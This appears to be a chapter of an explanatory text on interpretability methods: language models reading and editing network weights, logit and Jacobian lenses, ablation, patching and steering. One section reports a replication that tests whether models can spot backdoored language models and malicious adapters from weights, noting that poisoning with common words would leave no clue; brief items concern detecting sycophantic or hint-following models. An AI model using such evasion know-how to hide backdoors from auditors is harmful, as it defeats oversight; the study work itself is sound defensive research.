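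Some of the links found by reading weights are spurious. In the toy model of superposition, where five features share two dimensions, neighbouring features have a dot product of 0.31 even though they are unrelated. A transcoder with tens of thousands of features has hundreds of millions of feature pairs between two layers, and some of the accidental products will be large. A strong link can also have no effect. Suppose a feature for French text adds 2 to the input of a feature for Python code, which needs a total input of 6 to become active. On French text, the other inputs push the total far below zero, so the added 2 never activates the Python feature. The quickest way to tell these links from real ones is to run the model and check whether the two features are ever active together.

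### Models trained to be readable

Another approach is to train models that have fewer connections to sort through. OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes language models with an architecture close to GPT-2's, trained so that the vast majority of their weights are exactly zero. Each neuron in these models has only a few dozen connections, rather than the usual thousands.

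For each of several simple tasks, the researchers then removed as much of the model as they could without losing its ability to do the task. One task was to close a piece of text in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The remaining circuit used two neurons and one attention head. One neuron detected quotation marks, the other distinguished single marks from double ones, and the head copied the type of mark to the end of the text. This circuit still did the task when the researchers deleted the rest of the model, and the model failed when they deleted only the circuit.

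With so few connections, a researcher can follow each one by eye, and a zero weight reliably means there is no direct link. However, the researchers estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, so nobody is likely to train a frontier model this way soon. Researchers can also learn little from this result about the models people already use, which have dense weights.

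### GPT-6 Astra and weight-space programming

The most widely discussed recent work uses a language model to read the weights. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (2 November 2026), Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can tell what a small network does from its raw numbers, repair a faulty network, and write a working one from scratch. They released complete logs.

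Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, argues that the work combines two topics that belong apart: what a model can do with raw weights in its head, and what it can do once it has code to run. The eight experiments also differ in whether Astra could run the network it was studying:

| Task | Tools | Did Astra run the network? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
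| Name the game that each of four networks plays | None | No | 4 of 4 |
| Name the shape that each of three image generators draws | None | No | 3 of 3 |
| Name the training language of three small language models and find their copying heads | Python | No | Language right in 6 of 6 attempts, heads right in all three models |
| Repair a network that drives a car into a ramp | None | No | Success in all 1,024 test episodes |
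| Write networks for three games from the rules and source code | None | No | Beat networks trained for 100 million steps |
| Write a network that plays Go | Python | In some versions, up to 50 batches of games | Beat two small trained networks without test games, and an equally large one with 50 batches |
| Pick the sycophantic model from a pair | Python | In the second version only | 0 of 4 from weights, 3 of 3 with attention patterns |
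| Improve a language model's mathematics | Python | Yes, up to 50 rounds of practice problems | 7.9% to 48.1% |

Maier (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Programming* that the evidence is uneven. Some results rest on thousands of trials, and others on three or four correct answers to small problems the researchers designed themselves.

#### Naming the games

The four networks played Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway on a 10 × 10 board. Each had 17,253 weights. Astra received the weights as text, with no list of possible games and no tools, and named all four games correctly.

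The networks' design made their weights easier to read. Each network receives the board as five channels, which the prompt labelled with names such as "agent", "moving objects" and "obstacles". Each of the 500 inputs has a weight to all 32 neurons, so 16,000 of the network's 17,253 numbers, or 93%, belong to a labelled square of the board. In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) used three lines of code to calculate the length of each input's vector of 32 weights and plot the results as a heatmap. In the "agent" channel, Breakout's paddle appears as a row along the bottom, and Pac-Man's maze is easy to recognise. Goedecke thinks a person could name at least three of the games from the pictures.

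The maps are clear for the same reason that unused tokens in gpt-oss have short vectors. If an object never appears on a square during training, that input is always zero, so its weights receive no gradient and keep their small starting values. The first layer is therefore nearly a record of where each kind of object appeared.

#### The repair of Qwen3.5-0.8B

Qwen3.5-0.8B is a small open-weight language model from Alibaba. It often repeated the same reasoning on math problems until it reached its token limit. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, 93% of its answers reached the limit of 32,768 tokens, and it scored 7.9%.

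Astra had Python, the model's weights, and a budget for running the model on practice problems. According to IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, 85 of the first 96 practice answers hit the limit. Astra traced the repetition to one direction that the neurons of layers 15 and 19 write to the residual stream. Astra subtracted that direction from the output weights of 64 neurons in each of those layers. Each neuron has 1,024 output weights, so the edit changed 131,072 weights (2 × 64 × 1,024), or 0.016% of the model.

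| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| MATH-500 answers that reached the limit | 93.0% | 33.1% |

Astra made the change without gradients or training, but it did not work from the weights alone. It discovered the repetition by running the model, and it could test its ideas by running it again.

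The edit let the model use an ability it already had. Takehi and colleagues tested this by giving Astra the same task with Google's Gemma 3 270M, which rarely repeats itself. Gemma's MATH-500 score rose from 6.8% to 7.7% at best. *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026) reports the researchers' explanation that ordinary mistakes in arithmetic and algebra don't come from one local fault that an edit could remove. Takehi and colleagues mention the looping in their summary, but a reader who sees only "7.9% to 48.1%" could easily conclude that Astra had taught Qwen mathematics.

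Kundu repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 5.5 and got a similar improvement, from 6.7% to between 51.4% and 58.1%. Claude left layers 15 and 19 alone and edited the output instead. It lowered the probability of the word "Wait", which keeps the reasoning going, adjusted the logit of the marker that ends the reasoning, and scaled the final normalisation step. The last change shrinks all the logits together, which makes the model's choices more random. In the brightness network, for example, halving the logits 3 and −1 lowers the probability of A from 0.98 to 0.88. A little randomness helps a model leave a loop.

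The scaling alone raised the MATH-500 score to about 21% and produced nearly all of the gain on IFEval. A user could get much the same effect by changing a sampling setting instead of the weights. Neither Claude nor Astra could improve Gemma.

Two quite different edits fixed the looping. Either could be a good repair, but a higher score doesn't show that the editor found *the* cause, and it is weak evidence that the editor understood the weights. *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?* (2026) replaces the language model with a fixed algorithm that also edits weights using only forward passes. If a fixed algorithm can do this kind of work, then doing it well doesn't require reasoning about what the weights mean.

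Other results suggest that repairs like Qwen's are still exceptional. In *WeightBench*, Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026) tested several language models on 42 tasks and found that the best could read small networks and write working controllers, but couldn't yet patch language models or tell an impossible edit from a difficult one. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), however, reports that edits by language models performed about as well as ordinary further training, and that the sparsest changed only a few thousand weights. It concludes that the advantage of these edits is legibility rather than accuracy, since a researcher can find and read the change in the weights.

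### The Alan Turing Institute's replication

The day after the MIT work appeared, a team at the UK's Alan Turing Institute began a three-day attempt to reproduce it. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) showed each of the four game networks to Astra and to Claude Opus 5.5 three times. Each model named the game correctly in all 12 of its attempts. When the team shuffled the numbers within each weight matrix, both models' accuracy fell to chance, so they were using the weights and not guessing from the prompt. The much smaller Qwen3.8-27B, which Willison had tried on a laptop, was right in 50 of 132 attempts with real weights and 17 of 116 with shuffled ones.

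#### Where things are and what they do

The team then trained networks on three games of their own to test how much Astra could recover besides the board layout. One was Whac-A-Mole, in which moles appear in nine holes and the player hits them with an action that means "do nothing" in other games. Astra named the game in all three attempts and found the nine holes. An earlier version of the network with much less training had used only six holes, and Astra found exactly those six. But Astra incorrectly described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them and avoiding the hitting action.

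In another game, an asteroid falls towards a spaceship that fires at it. Astra correctly described a descent past moving hazards to a moving target at the bottom. It didn't identify the ship as the source of the hazards, and it called the game Frogger every time.

Astra's best result came from the third game, where the player stays on the middle row and the "up" and "down" actions fire shots. In one of three attempts, Astra reasoned that these actions must do something other than move the player, since they have strong, distinct weights even though the player never leaves the row. It concluded with 64% confidence that they shoot. This inference goes beyond reading a heatmap because it combines the first layer with the weights at the output end of the network. In the other two attempts, Astra mistook the targets for objects to catch.

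Goworek and colleagues conclude that reading a game network mostly means reading its input layer. The parts Astra missed are the important ones for a safety audit, because an auditor usually wants to know what a model does rather than which inputs it has received.

#### Networks that are programs

The team also reproduced the MIT result on writing networks. Astra's networks for Breakout scored 514, 550 and 307, compared with 517 in the MIT work. The team then asked Astra to write networks for a mirrored and an upside-down version of the game, which exist nowhere else. These networks averaged 515 on both versions, while Astra's network for the standard game scored almost nothing on them, so Astra wasn't recalling a Breakout network from its training data. The MIT comparison with ordinary training favored Astra, because the trained network scored only 25, and other researchers have trained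 networks that score 679 on a similar version of Breakout.

The networks that Astra writes are much easier to read than trained ones. The original Breakout network used only 815 of its 20,486 weights, and many of those have values in the hundreds, which makes its neurons behave like switches. Goworek and colleagues gave one of Astra's networks and the game's source code to two language models, which could analyse the weights in Python but not run the network. Both translated it into a short program that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested. Two neurons track which way the ball is moving, four predict the column where it will land, and the next layer moves the paddle there.

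A network trained in the ordinary way on the same game uses nearly all of its weights, which have a typical size of 0.08, and has no such clean translation. Writing the weights directly works badly when there is no simple program to write down. Astra's networks for recognising handwritten digits were right about 50% of the time, compared with 82% for a method that just compares each image with the average image of each digit, and 97% for a trained network.

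#### Finding a poisoned language model

Takehi and colleagues had suggested that language models might find hidden problems in a network without running it, but they hadn't tested this on a model with a backdoor. To test it, Goworek and colleagues trained pairs of language models with 190 million weights. One model in each pair was clean, and the other would write gibberish after a secret keyword. Astra could read the weights as text files but couldn't run any code.

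When the poisoned examples were spread throughout training, Astra picked the right model in 10 of 10 attempts. When the team added them in extra training at the end, it was right in 7 of 10, and guessing would do at least that well about 17% of the time. Astra also had to choose between a harmless and a malicious adapter (a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour). It was right in 23 of 32 cases, and guessing would do at least that well only about 1% of the time. But the team had made just four adapters, so one accidental difference between them could have helped Astra in many of the 32 cases.

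Astra never found the keyword in these tests or described what the poisoned model or malicious adapter would do. In all 10 of its successes with the first pair, it relied on a few rare tokens whose vectors were trained in the poisoned model's embedding but untouched in the clean model's. Astra took these tokens for the trigger, but they probably came from the gibberish, which the team had drawn at random from the entire vocabulary. An attacker whose poisoned text used only common words wouldn't leave this clue.

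Astra did no better than chance on two other adapters with a hidden trigger. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* notes that the networks in the MIT work are thousands of times smaller than Astra, so reading a frontier model this way is even further off.

### Calculation and recognition

A language model can give the right answer about a network because it worked out what the weights do, or because a few details reminded it of a famous example. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) tried to tell these two cases apart by testing Claude Opus 5.5, without tools, on image classifiers with about 125,000 weights.

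Claude examined a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and named the dataset with 90% confidence. It had correctly found that the output weights separate outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 from the other six. In the standard class order, those four are vehicles and the rest are animals. Ahmed then reordered the outputs to put the vehicles at 2, 4, 5 and 7, which is one of the symmetries that leave a network's behaviour unchanged. Claude found the group at its new position but still assumed the standard order, so it described trucks and ships as four-legged animals. It interpreted nine pairs of classes and got all of them wrong.

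The same weakness appeared with a satellite image classifier that was 99.57% accurate. Claude concluded with 70% confidence that the classifier recognised photographs of animals. Claude correctly noticed that a greenish feature favoured output 4, but called that output "frog" when it was "trees".

Claude's calculations were often excellent. It correctly worked out, from statistics that one type of normalisation stores, that certain networks had stopped training after about three updates. But when the dataset was unfamiliar, it could not tell what the numbers meant. Ahmed ran most of these tests only once, so it is uncertain how often such errors occur, but Kundu found a similar pattern with more repetition. Claude recognised all ten untrained networks as untrained, and its list of copying heads included the right one in all 15 attempts on small language models. But when asked what language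 those models had learned, it answered "English" all 15 times, although only one of the three had been trained on English.

Kundu also removed the board layout that had helped Astra. In his version, networks for Atari games read the console's 128 bytes of memory, which have no spatial arrangement. Claude still named the game in 14 of 20 attempts, identifying three of the four games. Published lists explain what many of these bytes store, so Claude may have matched the network's largest weights to bytes it remembered.

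Recognition is useful, and human experts also rely on knowing what common circuits look like. Fazl Barez of Oxford University, quoted by Hindustan Times, thinks Astra's ability probably comes from training on earlier human experiments of this kind. Relying on recognition becomes a problem when a network does something nobody has documented, which is what a safety audit most needs to catch.

Ahmed proposes a test that a language model couldn't pass by recognition alone. The researcher gives the model a network's weights and one input, and asks for the exact logits. A second version lets the model run Python but uses an obscure dataset of satellite images. If the model then identifies them, it failed earlier because it couldn't do so much arithmetic without running code. If it still answers "frog", it has trouble working out what the numbers mean.

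## Measuring how a unit affects the prediction

Multiplying a neuron's output weights by the unembedding shows which tokens the neuron would promote if it were active. To measure how much the neuron mattered for one prediction, a researcher also needs to know its activation on that text and how the later layers processed the neuron's output. This raises Bau's second question, what the network uses its information for.

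A neuron can affect the prediction both directly and indirectly. The vector it adds to the residual stream stays there until the unembedding reads it, so the neuron has a direct effect on the logits. Later attention heads and neurons also read that vector and change their own outputs, which creates an indirect effect. A neuron in the last layer has only a direct effect, while one at an earlier token has only an indirect effect because the unembedding reads the stream at the last token and attention has to carry the information there. Calculating the direct effect takes one multiplication, but measuring the indirect effect exactly requires changing the activation and running the rest of the model again.

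### Direct logit attribution

At the last token, leaving out a few constant biases, the final stream is a sum:

r = e + (outputs of all attention heads) + a_1 w_1 + a_2 w_2 + …

Here e is the token's starting vector, a_i is the activation of neuron i, and w_i is that neuron's list of output weights. The logit for a possible next token is the dot product of r with that token's unembedding vector u. The dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products, so each neuron adds a separate amount:

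contribution of neuron i = a_i (w_i · u)

Researchers call this direct logit attribution. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same formula to a whole layer or attention head by multiplying the unembedding by that part's output alone.

Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so researchers usually compare two tokens. Suppose the text is "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", and a neuron has an activation of 2 and output weights (1, 0, −1). Subtracting the unembedding vector for "Rome" from the one for "Paris" gives the direction (0.5, 0.2, −0.5). The neuron's contribution to Paris over Rome is

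2 × (1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.2 + (−1) × (−0.5)) = 2 × 1 = 2 logits

The odds of Paris against Rome are e raised to the difference between their logits. The neuron adds 2 to that difference, so it multiplies the odds by e², or about 7.4. If the two cities would otherwise be equally likely, the neuron raises Paris's share of their combined probability from 50% to 88%.

#### The effect of normalisation

Most models rescale the final stream before the unembedding. If this step halves the vector, the neuron contributes 1 logit instead of 2 and multiplies the odds by only about 2.7. Researchers usually use the divisor from the actual run and hold it fixed, so that all the contributions still add up to the real logit.

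But the neuron also affects the divisor. Suppose the final stream is (2, 2, −2), of which the neuron wrote (2, 0, −2). The root mean square of the entries is 2, so the normalised stream is (1, 1, −1), and Paris leads by 1.2 logits. With the divisor held fixed, attribution assigns 1.0 of this lead to the neuron. If we delete the neuron's part, the stream becomes (0, 2, 0), the divisor falls to about 1.15, and Paris still leads by about 0.35. Deleting the neuron reduces the lead by about 0.85 logits, not 1.0, because the smaller divisor enlarges the rest of the stream.

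In a real model, one neuron among thousands rarely changes the divisor much. The exception is a neuron that writes strongly to a part of the stream that has no weight in the unembedding. Suppose the stream above has a fourth entry with zero weight in every token's unembedding vector. A neuron that raises this entry from 0 to 6 doubles the divisor, from 1.73 to 3.46, and halves every logit. Its direct attribution to every token is zero, but it makes the model's prediction much less certain.

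#### Looking at one unit in isolation

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports a puzzle that comes from scoring each unit separately. The researchers prompted GPT-2 small with sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where any two-digit number above 11 is a sensible answer. They studied features from cross-layer transcoders, which imitate the model's neuron layers with sparse features that can write to every later layer.

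The feature with the most influence on the answer "18" was most active just before large years in passages full of dates, and it promoted large numbers, as expected. But its attribution scores hardly depended on the starting year, and it promoted 62 even when the war began in 1790. Goodfire isn't sure why, but suggests that attribution measures one feature alone, while the texts that activate it reflect all the features working together. If another feature suppresses the years before 90, the two could produce the right answer together, but this wouldn't be visible in either feature's score.

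### The logit lens

Direct logit attribution splits up the final stream. The logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, takes the whole stream partway through the model and applies the last step early:

prediction at layer ℓ = softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ))

Here h_ℓ is the stream after layer ℓ, "norm" is the model's final normalisation, and W_U is the unembedding. As *U-Space* (2026) notes, the formula treats the later layers as if they left the stream unchanged. Researchers usually display the results as a grid showing the most likely token at each layer and position. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of a 12-layer model that reads "A B C A B". The token C might enter the top 20 candidates at layer 6, then climb until it ranks first at the final layer.

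The logit lens is least reliable in early and middle layers, which may store information in a form that the unembedding can't decode. Suppose the stream at a middle layer already encodes Paris as (0, 1, 0), and a later layer responds by adding (1, 0, −1). Ignoring normalisation, the logit lens gives Paris a lead of only 0.2 at the middle layer, compared with 1.2 for the final stream, (1, 1, −1). A reader would wrongly conclude that the model determined the answer in the later layer, when that layer only converted it into a form the unembedding can decode.

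The lens is also biased. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that in GPT-Neo-2.7B it favoured some tokens over others almost until the end of the network. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that the lens's top predictions in early layers came mostly from outside the 1,000 most common tokens, probably because tens of thousands of tokens fall outside that group and a nearly meaningless reading will usually be one of them.

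Even a clear reading shows only what is present in the stream. *PatchLens* (2026) points out that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model depends on may never rank first. In *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), the correct answer was readable with the logit lens in 23% to 42% of the cases where a model failed to choose it. The tuned lens gave a similar range, but only 36% to 59% of the failures where the answer was readable with at least one lens were readable with both. Whether a model appears to have known the answer therefore depends partly on which lens the researcher used.

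### The tuned lens

The tuned lens adds a translation step for each layer:

prediction at layer ℓ = softmax(W_U norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ))

Training adjusts the matrix A_ℓ and the vector b_ℓ until the prediction matches the model's own final prediction as closely as possible, so the method needs no labelled examples. In the Paris example, the tuned lens could learn to turn (0, 1, 0) into (1, 1, −1) and show the choice at the layer where the model made it. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) reports a real case in which a model completes a phrase about the best of times with "worst". With the logit lens, the change from "best" to "worst" appeared only in layers 9 to 11, and earlier layers looked like noise. The tuned lens showed the change six layers earlier.

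This training also creates the method's main weakness. The tuned lens learns to predict the final answer from any clue in the stream, so it may report an answer that the model hasn't computed yet. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tested it at Anthropic on Claude Sonnet 4.5. One question required the model to identify Mars before answering "red". The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the model onwards, while "Mars" appeared only lower in its rankings.

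In roughly the first third of the model, the team found that the tuned lens's matrix did almost nothing. The lens outperformed the logit lens there because of the vector b_ℓ, which is the same for every text. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* found that the tuned lens's early predictions are mostly common words, but it tested whether training had introduced this as a bias and concluded that the predictions reflect real information. The two studies disagree about early layers, but they used different models, so both may be right. A researcher can check a particular lens by removing b_ℓ and seeing whether it still outperforms the logit lens.

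Size has also limited the tuned lens. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, whose stream has 8,192 entries, one full matrix has about 67 million weights. In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) store only the matrix's difference from the identity matrix, as the product of two thin matrices, which takes about one million weights. This let them cover LLaMA-3.3-70B with 482 lenses, on attention and neuron layers as well as the stream. They found that changing the activations did not necessarily have the most effect where a behaviour was easiest to see, so a researcher who uses the lens to choose where to edit may be editing the wrong part.

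### The Jacobian lens

In 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced a lens that measures effects instead of learning to predict the answer. A Jacobian is a table of slopes. Here it records how much each entry of the final stream changes when one entry of the stream at layer ℓ rises slightly. The team averaged these tables over 1,000 passages of text, and over the effects on the current token and all later ones, to get one matrix J_ℓ per layer:

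lens reading at layer ℓ = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

In the Paris example, raising the second entry by 1 at the middle layer adds (1, 1, −1) to the final stream, so this lens also gives Paris its full lead of 1.2. Because the average includes effects on later tokens, the lens can find words that the model isn't about to output. Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens* gives the example of a Qwen model asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The model answers correctly without writing out any reasoning, but it needs "spider" as an intermediate step, and that word is in neither the question nor the answer.

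Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues tested the Jacobian, logit and tuned lenses on six sets of prompts with a known unspoken step. The Jacobian lens found the step most reliably on every set, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two sets. On questions with several steps, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the unspoken word from the stream changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the logit or tuned lens's direction. In most layers, the Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token. The team regards this as an advantage because the lens was not built to anticipate the output.

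*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which an outside researcher wrote at Anthropic's request, explains why slopes work better here than a trained translation. A model that represents basketball at a middle layer will often represent related ideas at the final layer, and the tuned lens learns to output those too. A very small change is unlikely to trigger that further processing, so the slope more closely reflects what the stream contains at the middle layer.

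Averaging also hides effects that vary between contexts. If a direction raises "yes" by 1 logit in half of all contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other half, its average effect is zero, and the lens won't show it. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, prove that the lens favours directions whose effects are large, steady across later tokens and consistent across contexts. They give the example of a prompt that announces "today is opposite day", after which the model has to process familiar concepts differently. They also found that in four open-weight models, the average table of slopes was quite unlike the tables for individual texts. A clear reading may therefore describe what an activation usually does but miss what it does in the text being studied.

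The lens has one direction per token, so it showed "blackmail" only as "black". Its readings in roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. *U-Space* mentions a variant, the R-Lens, that limits the build-up of errors in the slopes and reads earlier layers more cleanly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' natural language autoencoders can produce whole sentences but need far more compute.

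The review recommends the Jacobian lens for forming hypotheses and expects some false positives. One commenter tested whether it could detect models that silently followed a hint. It scored 0.746, beating the 0.690 of a method that only counted words in the transcript, but by less than the margin set in advance. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) takes the sensible precaution of following every reading, from any kind of lens, with an experiment that changes the activations.

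### Ablation, patching and steering

Researchers have three main ways to change an activation, and each supports a stronger claim than the one before but requires larger assumptions. Ablation removes what a unit contributes and can show that the prediction depends on it. Patching copies in the unit's activation from another input and can show that the unit carries the difference between the two inputs. Steering sets the activation to a value the researcher chooses, or adds that value to it, and can show that the unit is able to control the output.

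The neuron from the Eiffel Tower example adds 1 logit to Paris over Rome for each unit of activation. Suppose its average activation over ordinary text is 1.5, and its activation on the same sentence about the Colosseum is 0.3. With no normalisation and no response from later layers, the tests give these results:

| Test | New activation | Change in Paris over Rome | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
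| Ablation with zero | 0 | −2 | Zero means "no information", and the model can handle it |
| Ablation with the mean | 1.5 | −0.5 | The average is a neutral and realistic value |
| Ablation with values from three other texts | 0.9, 1.4 and 2.2 | −1.1, −0.6 and +0.2 | The other texts are a fair comparison |
| Patching from the Colosseum sentence | 0.3 | −1.7 | The sentences differ only in the relevant way |
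| Steering | 10 | +8 | The model responds to 10 as it does to ordinary values |

#### Choosing a replacement for ablation

Replacing an activation with zero removes both its information about the current text and the constant amount the neuron normally supplies, while replacing it with its average keeps the constant amount. For massive activations, zeroing ruins a model's predictions, but using the average does no damage.

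The average is a poor replacement when a unit has two typical values. If a sentiment unit is near 1 on favourable reviews and near −1 on unfavourable ones, its average of about 0 is typical of neither. The same problem affects features with several dimensions. If a model represents the seven days of the week as points on a circle, their average is the centre, which doesn't correspond to any day.

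Resampling replaces a unit's value with the value it has when the model reads a randomly chosen text, so the replacement is one the model actually produces. The researcher repeats the test with many texts and averages the results. If the test replaces several units at once, taking all their values from the same text is safer, because values from different texts may form a combination the model could never produce.

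Arora and colleagues used the mean to test whether a small circuit of neurons can do a task by itself. Llama 3.1 8B had to continue "The parents" with "are" rather than "is". They set every neuron outside the circuit to its average and measured how much of the gap between the two logits survived:

faithfulness = (gap with the circuit only − gap with everything ablated) / (gap in the full model − gap with everything ablated)

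If the three gaps are 3.3, 0.5 and 4, the circuit's faithfulness is (3.3 − 0.5) / (4 − 0.5), or 80%. The team also ablated only the circuit, to check that the rest of the model could no longer do the task. On average across four versions of the task, circuits of about 200 neurons passed both tests almost perfectly.

#### Patching

A patch is easier to interpret when the two inputs differ in little besides the property being studied. "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "The Colosseum is in the city of" differ mainly in the landmark, so if patching a neuron changes the answer from Paris to Rome, the neuron probably carries information about the landmark or its location. If the second input were a recipe, the patch would also change the topic, style and grammar. Researchers usually patch in both directions. Copying the Colosseum activation into the Eiffel Tower run tests whether the original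 value is necessary for the answer "Paris". Copying the Eiffel Tower activation into the Colosseum run tests whether that value is enough to produce "Paris".

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues applied the idea to directions. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The model chose soccer. When they swapped the amounts of the "Soccer" and "Rugby" directions in the stream and changed nothing else there, the model answered "Rugby".

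A successful patch may have more than one explanation. For the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", replacing France with another country in the middle of the model changes the capital the model names. This suggests that the model first identifies France and then looks up its capital. Another possibility, raised in the review, is that the directions for France and Paris are similar, so changing one partly changes the other. If so, patching the answer directly should work at least as well as patching the country. The Anthropic team found that patching the country worked much better in the relevant layers, which supports the two-step account. The reviewer's replication on Qwen 3.6 27B was less clear, because the two patches worked about equally well for some prompts.

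#### Steering

To steer a model, a researcher usually adds a multiple of a direction to the stream:

h' = h + αv

Here v is the direction and α sets the strength. The direction never perfectly matches the intended concept. If 10% of v is something else, multiplying v by 20 also multiplies that part by 20. The reviewer expects such errors to matter more when researchers change activations than when they only read them, and adds that it is hard to rule out that steering is "just breaking the model".

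Steering towards a word can also make the model output the word without changing what it is thinking about. In one experiment that addresses this, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, added the direction for "lightning" throughout the user's message, and asked what it noticed. The model output "lightning" at the point in its reply where it named the thought, and not earlier. If steering had only made the word more likely, it would probably have appeared at other points too.

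In most steering experiments, the minimum control is a random vector of the same length. If random vectors change the output just as often, the chosen one has no special role. Testing several values of the steering strength α also helps, because an effect that grows smoothly from small values is better evidence than one that appears suddenly just before the text becomes incoherent.

### How these tests lead to false conclusions

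#### Compensation by later layers

Suppose neuron A has an activation of 2 on the Eiffel Tower sentence and adds 1 logit to Paris over Rome per unit of activation. A later neuron does the same job, but A suppresses it:

B = ReLU(1.5 − A)

| Change | A | B | Paris over Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Remove A | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Remove B | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Remove both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing A causes a drop of only 0.5 logits, although A supplies all 2 in the normal run. A researcher who relied on ablation would conclude that A hardly matters. Direct logit attribution measures what A contributes on this text, while ablation measures how the model would perform without A. A large gap between the two suggests that later layers have compensated for the removal.

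To separate A's direct effect from its effect through B, the researcher can remove A while holding B at its original value of 0. The logit for Paris then falls by 2, which is A's direct effect. When B is allowed to change, it restores 1.5 of those logits.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues used a similar control. They split the model's representation of a concept into a small part along Jacobian lens directions and a remainder that held about 93% of the variation. Swapping the small part brought the new concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. The remainder may have some influence of its own, or later layers may use it to recompute the concept and write it back along the lens directions. When the team held those directions at their original values in every layer, the remainder's success rate fell to zero.

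#### Units that back each other up

Two units, A and B, can also do the same job. Suppose each supplies an input of 1 to a later neuron, which needs a total of at least 1 from them to give its full output. Removing either unit leaves the output unchanged, so neither seems to matter when tested separately, even though removing both stops the output. If the later neuron instead needs a total of 2 to respond at all, removing either unit stops the output, and each seems responsible for the whole effect when tested separately.

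Because units can back each other up, the effects of ablating them individually don't have to add up to the effect of ablating them together, and units with no individual effect can include the most important ones. Testing pairs helps only when the researcher has a good idea of which pairs to try, such as neurons with similar output weights. Researchers can also find backups by ablating a whole group and restoring its members one at a time.

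Arora and colleagues' gradient method can handle thousands of neurons in one calculation. It holds fixed the normalisation divisor, the attention proportions and part of each gated neuron, then multiplies each activation by its slope. In the example where A suppresses B, a small change in A leaves B at zero, so the method attributes the full 2 logits to A. It would also not measure the compensation that occurs when A is removed completely. The team therefore uses gradients only to choose the neurons, and tests the resulting circuit by ablation in the original model.

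#### Activations the model never produces

Extreme values can switch on parts of the model that play no role in its normal behaviour. Suppose neuron A never exceeds 2 on real text, and a later neuron has the formula

D = ReLU(A − 5)

and takes 3 logits away from Paris for each unit of its own activation. On real text, D is always 0. If a researcher sets A to 10, A's direct effect on Paris rises by 8, but D becomes 5 and removes 15. The neuron that normally favours Paris now produces Rome. The experiment correctly shows what happens at 10 and gives the wrong answer about what A does at 2.

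Negative values can be just as artificial. Setting a ReLU neuron to −10 gives it an activation it can't normally have, because ReLU outputs are never negative. A gated neuron can go negative, but perhaps only to −1, and its negative activations may occur in response to a different subject than its positive ones. A researcher who first records the neuron's normal minimum and maximum can keep most tests within that range and label the others as extrapolation.

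### The Neuron Persona Library

The Neuron Persona Library, a website published in October 2026, presents the results of steering every neuron in one chat model. Its makers pushed each of the 442,368 neurons by itself, first up and then down, and asked the model, "Who are you?" each time. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or 3.9%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. Visitors can search these replies or look up any neuron by layer and number.

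The 34,220 persona replies come from between 17,110 and 34,220 neurons, because a neuron pushed both ways can appear twice. The total is therefore not a count of characters hidden in the model. Another 35,074 replies were off-topic, and in 8,827 the model was still an assistant but a very strange one. Many of the pushes seem to have disturbed the model's usual answer without replacing it with a character.

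Earlier work suggests that pushing on one neuron could produce a persona even if the neuron doesn't represent one. The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds that role prompts can push AI chatbots out of ...* describes a direction that the researchers call the Assistant Axis. They compared 275 roles in three open-weight models and found advisers and tutors at one end of the axis, and ghosts, hermits and bards at the other. Pushing a model away from the assistant end made it more willing to take on another identity. A strong push on any neuron whose output weights point in that direction could have the same effect, whatever the neuron normally does.

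The neuron's usual subject might then influence which character appears. Mowshowitz quotes Cammarata's description of a neuron that tracks a feeling of righteousness when a bargain works better than the expensive alternative. Cammarata and his colleagues have found that neurons for feelings and social cues like this are among the most common. If someone increased that neuron's activation enough, the model might introduce itself as a proud bargain hunter. This persona would exaggerate the neuron's ordinary role, and a reader could easily mistake it for a character that already existed in the model.

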